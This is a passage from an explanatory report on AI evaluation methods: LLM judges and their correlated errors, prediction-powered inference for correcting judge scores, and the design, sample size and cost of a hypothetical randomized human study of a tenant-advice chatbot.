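$$\text{FMR} = \frac{\text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on original images}} \times 100\%.$$

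ResNet50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.3% of the original images and 30.6% of the altered ones, which gives a score of about 40%. A version trained on images with unusual textures scored almost the same, although it did 6 points better on an established robustness benchmark with fixed images. Its apparent robustness therefore did not carry over to alterations that adapted to the model, which would have been expensive to discover with human checkers.

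However, the method can find only weaknesses that the voting models do not share. For example, if the tested model fails on 40 of 100 altered photographs that people can still recognise, and the voting models fail on 25 of those 40, the program rejects the 25 and returns to milder versions. If the tested model recognises the milder versions, its accuracy comes out at 85% instead of 60%. The score can also be too low, because the voting models may keep the original label for a picture in which people would now see something else, and the tested model is then marked wrong for agreeing with people.

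Zhang and colleagues accept that their results depend on the voting models, which may do badly in specialised fields such as medical imaging. They chose models from different sources to limit shared errors, and their framework also allows human checkers to replace the vote. The risk of shared errors seems smaller for the classifiers they tested, which were trained on a fixed dataset, than for a new foundation model tested by similar models.

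Language models tend to make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged the others, it overstated the accuracy of those weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors are more similar among more accurate models.

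Using several judges therefore helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ the average correlation between their errors. For ten verdicts from five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, the correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4.

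Wrong reference labels may explain part of this, because when a label is wrong, three judges that answer correctly will all be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they tested this on the ten weaker judges, which made so many mistakes that a few bad labels had little effect. For judges that are right more than 90% of the time, bad labels could account for a large share of the apparent errors.

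More varied judges can help. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so independence does not make up for a lack of accuracy. A different type of judge may not be independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, faster kind of grading model.

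### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Instead of choosing between people and a model judge, researchers can have people label a small sample and use it to correct the judge's scores on a much larger one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Let $s$ be a person's verdict on an output (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail) and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's. With $N$ unlabelled outputs and $n$ labelled ones, the estimated pass rate is

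$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right).$$

The second term subtracts the judge's average error, measured on the labelled outputs. If the judge passes 78% of the unlabelled outputs and 79% of the labelled ones, but people pass 71% of the labelled ones, the judge's average error is 8 points and the estimate is 78 − 8 = 70%.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it agrees with people. Say the true pass rate is 70%, people label 300 outputs, and the judge scores another 10,000. Human labels alone give a standard error of

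$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{300}} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time, with balanced errors, wrongly passes 5% of the outputs and wrongly fails another 5%. The difference $s - \tilde{s}$ then has a variance of 0.10, and the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.10}{300}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

If the judge agrees only 75% of the time, again with balanced errors, the variance of the difference is 0.25. This is higher than the human labels' variance of 0.21, so the standard error rises to about 2.9 points, and the researchers would have gotten a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

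They can avoid this by giving the judge less weight. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose a weight $\lambda$ from the data, which leads to the estimate

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \lambda\hat{\theta} + (1 - \lambda)\,\bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the human labels. The best weight in this example is about 0.74 for the better judge and 0.39 for the worse one. The last column of the table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

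| | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, best weight | Equivalent human labels, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 2.6 | 2.6 | 300 |
| With a judge that agrees 90% of the time | 1.9 | 1.7 | about 690 |
| With a judge that agrees 75% of the time | 2.9 | 2.4 | about 360 |

The judge's errors may not cancel out. If all the errors of the 90% judge were undeserved passes, its uncorrected pass rate would be about 80%, which is 10 points too high despite a standard error of only 0.4 points. The correction would remove the bias but raise the standard error to about 1.8 points.

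Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit will often apply to a new model that is better than all existing ones, which is where researchers most want to use fewer labels. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

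The method also needs enough labels to estimate the judge's error. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 labelled items, because with very few labels the correction can do worse than human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the judge must be independent of the labelled sample. If researchers adjust the judge's prompt until it matches people on the 300 labelled outputs, its error on them will be smaller than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too weak. The correction also cannot remove biases from the human labels, because it treats those labels as the truth.

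For robustness tests, the most serious limitation is that the labelled outputs must come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Suppose a model judge's errors balance out on answers to the original prompts, but casually worded prompts lead to shorter answers, and the judge wrongly fails an extra 8% of these. People would pass 70% of the answers to either kind of prompt. If they label only answers to the original prompts, the correction is zero on average, and the estimated pass rate for casual prompts is about 62%, which falsely suggests an 8-point loss of robustness. Labelling more answers to the original prompts would not fix this error.

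Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some forms of distribution shift, but researchers generally need new labels for each kind of change. Testing ten wordings with 300 labels each would take 3,000 labels. With the 90% judge at full weight, this would be as precise as about 5,900 human labels without a judge. Researchers also need new labels for attacks, because in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. At 300 labels per combination, testing five attacks on four models would take 6,000 labels, nearly as many as the researchers collected for that whole study.

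## How would one design a human evaluation of robustness?

A hypothetical housing charity wants to offer tenants a chatbot that advises them on their rights. The chatbot runs on a company's foundation model, with instructions that the charity has added. It does well on a benchmark of legal questions written by lawyers, but the charity wants to know whether it also works when worried tenants describe their own problems. The charity's figures and the local law in this example are also invented.

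### The claim and the outcome

The charity needs a claim that the study could prove wrong. Its claim is that when private tenants describe in their own words a problem with repairs, a deposit or a notice to leave, the share who end up with the right next step is less than 10 percentage points lower than when the chatbot receives a complete standard description. Owotogbe and colleagues also want auditors to justify whatever a claim leaves out. The charity's claim leaves out council tenants because they have different rights, and deliberate attacks because those need red teaming.

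The outcome is what the tenant decides to do. In this example, a tenant has 14 days to challenge a notice to leave, so the right next step is to file a challenge before the deadline. If the chatbot explains this perfectly and the tenant still decides to move out, the conversation counts as a failure.

The charity should choose this outcome before it collects any data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for studies that assign people to groups by chance, and recommends committing to one main outcome in advance. Suppose the charity measured ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and reported the most striking one. It would have a 40% chance of finding a difference by luck.

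The 10-point limit is a value judgement. If 1,000 tenants use the chatbot, a 10-point fall means 100 more of them leave with the wrong plan. Advisers and tenants should agree on the limit beforehand, because it is tempting to relax it after seeing the results.

### Cases and wordings

To learn how people talk about these problems, the charity asks 30 tenants to describe one they have had, and asks its advisers which misunderstandings they hear most often. One tenant writes, "landlord wants me out cos I moaned about the damp, can he do that??" The tenant leaves out the date of the notice and asks whether the landlord is allowed to do this, rather than what to do about it.

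As in any robustness test, people have to check these descriptions. Advisers decide whether each one still calls for the same next step, and tenants decide whether anybody would really write it. For example, "I've been evicted" may mean that a letter has arrived or that the landlord has changed the locks, which call for different actions. The charity runs the approved descriptions as a small benchmark so that it can fix obvious faults before paying any participants.

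Advisers then write 24 cases based on this material and agree on the right next step for each. Participants would tend to copy the phrasing of a written summary, so each case consists of a photographed letter, a voice message from the landlord and a calendar. The right answer depends on these three items, whatever the participant types. Real tenants make mistakes such as writing "I've been evicted" when the letter is only a notice, and the study should include the consequences.

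### The two groups

A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. People in the first group find a complete standard description of the case in the message box and send it. People in the second group find an empty box and describe the case themselves. After the first message, everyone can continue the conversation as they like. They then write down what they would do next and by when. Each person handles four cases and stays in the same group throughout, because sending standard descriptions would teach them what to mention in their own.

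*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring people's experience with AI before assigning them to groups, and balancing the groups on that measure, because experienced users may get better results from a chatbot.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had studied how access to AI affects human performance. The interviewees pointed out that participants in such studies know whether they have AI help, and that their expectations may affect the result. This matters less in the charity's study because both groups use the same chatbot.

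One weakness is that the standard description may help the participant as well as the chatbot, because it picks out the important facts. The charity can check for this by comparing the chatbot's first replies in the two groups. If the replies are equally good but people in the first group still choose better, the description probably helped them directly. Another weakness is that participants are acting out somebody else's problem.

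### The number of participants

The charity expects 80% of conversations that begin with the standard description to end well, and it wants to detect a fall to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). If all conversations were independent, the number needed in each group would be

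$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ is 0.8, $p_2$ is 0.7 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.75. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The square roots reflect how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The formula gives 293.2, or 294 conversations per group after rounding up. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many.

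Four conversations with the same person are not independent, since someone who reads letters carefully will tend to do well on all four. The intra-class correlation, $\rho$, measures this as the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people. With $m$ cases per person, the charity has to multiply the number of conversations by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6,$$

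assuming a correlation of 0.2. It therefore needs about 470 conversations per group, or 118 people with four cases each. The 0.2 is a guess that the charity should check in a pilot study. If the correlation were 0.4, it would need 162 people per group.

With 236 participants, the study would be larger than most of its kind. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. The Oxford study of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 participants and ten scenarios, but it compared three language models and a control group.

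Finding no significant difference would not prove the charity's claim, because a very small study would rarely find one even if a real difference existed. The charity should look at the range of falls that fit the data. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for three possible results with 118 people per group. A negative fall means people did better when using their own words.

| Standard description | Own words | Fall, in points | Is the fall less than 10 points? |
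|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 2 (−5 to 9) | Yes |
| 80% | 75% | 5 (−2 to 12) | Undecided |
| 80% | 60% | 20 (13 to 27) | No |

If wording made no difference, a study of this size would have about an 86% chance of ruling out a 10-point drop.

### The cost

Assume that each session takes 12 minutes for instructions plus 12 minutes per case, that participants earn £15 an hour, and that recruiting each one costs another £10. Two advisers, paid £40 an hour, each spend three minutes scoring each answer. The number of cases per participant then affects the cost as follows.

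| Cases per person | People in both groups | Conversations | Participants and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 588 | 588 | £11,800 |
| 2 | 354 | 708 | £9,600 |
| 4 | 236 | 944 | £9,700 |
| 8 | 178 | 1,424 | £12,300 |

Two cases and four cases cost about the same. With four, the charity has to find 118 fewer tenants and gets more conversations to learn from.

If about 10% of people drop out, the charity should recruit 132 per group. The full budget, counting everyone recruited as paid in full, is then:

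| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from tenants | 30 people at £20 | £600 |
| Writing and checking cases | 24 cases, 3 hours each at £40 | £2,880 |
| Pilot study | 20 people at £25 | £500 |
| Participants | 264 people at £25 | £6,600 |
| Scoring, including disagreements | 100 hours at £40 | £4,000 |
| Researcher | 25 days at £300 | £7,500 |
| Total | | £22,080 |

Participants account for less than a third of the total cost. Much of the preparation would already be done for a repeat with the same cases, which would cost about £13,000 if it took eight days of the researcher's time. Lawyers, nurses or other specialists would cost far more than tenants. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

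### Scoring and analysis

Two housing advisers read each participant's plan alongside the case. They don't see the conversation, the participant's group or each other's scores, so they can't favour the result they expect. They mark each plan as right, wrong or harmful. Only "right" counts as success, but the charity should report harmful plans separately, because an unnecessary move out of a home is worse than an unnecessary phone call.

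A third adviser settles disagreements. Before the study begins, the advisers practise on answers from the pilot and clarify any rules that they read differently. If each of them marks 75% of plans as right and they agree on this for 90% of plans, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.73.$$

A much lower figure would suggest that the charity needs clearer rules, or that some cases have more than one reasonable next step.

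For the main analysis, the charity calculates each participant's share of right plans and compares the average share in the two groups, so each person counts once. Treating all 944 conversations as independent would raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 12%.

Everyone stays in the group the computer assigned them to, even participants who rewrote the standard description before sending it. Moving or removing them would spoil the random assignment, because people who rewrite messages may also be more confident or more careful. The charity can run a second analysis without them to see whether they affect the result.

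Some researchers think such studies put too much emphasis on statistical tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a study should measure success at several key points and describe how people use the AI, instead of treating whether the AI helped as a single yes-or-no question. A charity deciding whether to launch a chatbot does need a yes-or-no answer, but the detail will help it fix the chatbot.

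For example, out of 100 conversations that people begin in their own words, 80 might mention the date of the notice, and the chatbot might ask for it in 10 of the other 20. It then gives the right advice in 85 of the 90 conversations where it has the date, and 70 participants follow that advice. Missing dates account for 10 failures, wrong advice for 5, and participants not following the right advice for 15. A better legal model could fix only the 5, whereas a short summary of the next step and its deadline might prevent some of the 15.

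Someone has to read the conversations to find such patterns. According to Nature Asia (2026), researchers in the Oxford study inspected 30 conversations by hand and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information.

### Subgroups and worst cases

The charity should report results by subgroup, as Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend. It is particularly concerned about tenants who speak English as a second language. If they make up a quarter of the participants, each group will include about 30 of them, and the fall measured for them will have a margin of error of about 14 points. The study could therefore detect a disastrous fall among these tenants but not a moderate one.

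It is even harder to show that wording affects one group of tenants more than another. Suppose half of the participants are second-language speakers. The estimate for each half has twice the variance of the full-sample estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles it again. The charity would therefore need four times as many people, or 944, to detect a 10-point difference between the two groups' falls. It would be cheaper to recruit extra second-language speakers, report their results separately, and give them their true weight in the overall average.

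The charity should also look at the cases with the lowest scores, but chance makes them seem harder than they are. Each of the 24 cases comes up about 20 times in each group, so even if every case had a true success rate of 70%, the lowest of the 24 scores would be around 50% on average. The charity should therefore test the worst few cases again with new participants before drawing conclusions from their scores. It can investigate a harmful plan right away, because one conversation in which the chatbot tells a tenant to stop paying rent is enough to show that this can happen.

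### What to record

Before the study starts, the charity should publish its claim, main outcome, sample size, rules for excluding participants and planned analysis. Afterwards, it should report any changes to the plan, how many people it approached, and how many it assigned, lost and analysed in each group.

Other researchers would also need the cases, the standard descriptions, the instructions to participants and advisers, the scoring rules, and images of the interface. They would need to know the exact version of the model, the charity's added instructions, the settings, and the dates of the conversations. The charity can share the conversations if participants agree and it removes personal details, which people may include even when acting out a case.

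*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out four levels of openness. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share their materials and data, and then have an outsider verify both. At the fourth level, other researchers redo the analysis or repeat the study with new people. The guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which researchers reanalysed existing data in their own way. They reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but closely matched its estimate only 34% of the time. If the charity reports a fall of 6 points, another analyst might find 3 or 9 in the same data, which matters when the limit is 10.

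### Where published guidance asks for more

The charity's plan follows much, but not all, of the published advice. For new claims about the effects of AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%, because false alarms in a young field can set bad precedents. At that level, the charity would need 200 people per group, and the total cost would rise to about £29,000. With only 118 people per group, its chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would drop by more than a third, to about 50%.

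A false alarm would delay a useful service, but a missed fall could lead to tenants losing their homes. The charity can therefore reasonably keep the 5% level, as long as it reports the full interval and does not treat 5% as a pass mark. The guidelines have not yet been tested in practice, so nobody knows how much following them improves a study.

A comparison of two wordings also can't show whether the chatbot is better than no chatbot. The charity could add a third group that uses only ordinary web pages, for about £5,200. One of the researchers in the study by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating in such groups, since anyone can open another chatbot. Others suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or letting them admit afterwards, without penalty, that they had used a chatbot. A fourth group could speak to a human adviser. Wei and colleagues provide a checklist for designing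 and reporting such human baselines.

Owotogbe and colleagues want an independent reviewer with enough access to judge the evidence, which matters here because the charity has an interest in a good result. Because the charity depends on a company's model, it should also say that its conclusion may not hold if the company changes the model.

### When the model changes faster than the study

The whole study might take 12 weeks, and the company could replace the model during that time. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests while his team was planning a study. Another interviewee said reviewers ask why a study did not also test some other model, although that would mean recruiting new participants.

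The charity should ask the company to keep one version available until the study ends. If the company refuses, the charity can run both groups over the same days, so that any update affects them equally. The comparison is then still fair, but the chatbot may have changed during the study. Sending the chatbot the same 50 stored messages every morning would help show when it has changed.

A finished study is still useful after the model changes, because participants write their opening messages before seeing a reply from the chatbot. The charity can save all 472 opening messages from the second group, with the cases and the right next steps, and use them as a benchmark for every later version. Advisers or a model judge can check whether the first reply gives the right advice or asks for the missing fact. If the charity uses a model judge, it can correct the judge's errors with a sample of human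 labels.

The rest of each conversation becomes outdated much sooner. A participant's second message responds to a reply that the new model might never give, and the participant's final decision depends on everything the chatbot said. If a new version gives the same advice but mentions the deadline late in a longer answer, its benchmark score could stay the same while more tenants miss the deadline.

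Raman and colleagues argue that testing in stages limits the cost and brings most of it forward. The charity could use three stages:

1. **After every update**, it runs the saved messages overnight and has an adviser read the replies that changed most. If the score falls, it keeps the old version or repairs the new one.
2. **After an update that changes how the chatbot asks questions or presents advice**, it runs a small study with 30 people per group. Participants and scoring cost about £2,500. A study of this size can reliably detect only large falls, such as from 80% to 60%, but it can finish within two weeks.
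3. **Once a year, or when an earlier stage gives a worrying result**, it repeats the full study with some new cases. It keeps some of the old ones so that it can compare the results.

Besides a change of model, Owotogbe and colleagues list changes in users, data, attacks and conditions of use as reasons to bring people back. If the 14-day deadline became seven days, the charity would have to correct the answer key before running even the first stage. If it opened the service to council tenants, the saved messages would come from the wrong people. Tenants' habits may also change as they get used to chatbots, slowly making old opening messages less typical even if the service stays the same.

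The release of a new version can provide evidence. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often introduce products in phases, which makes an experiment inexpensive. The charity could give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its visitors for two weeks, ask all visitors what they plan to do next, and have advisers follow up with a sample from each half. These tenants would have real problems, so an adviser who finds a harmful plan should contact the tenant immediately.
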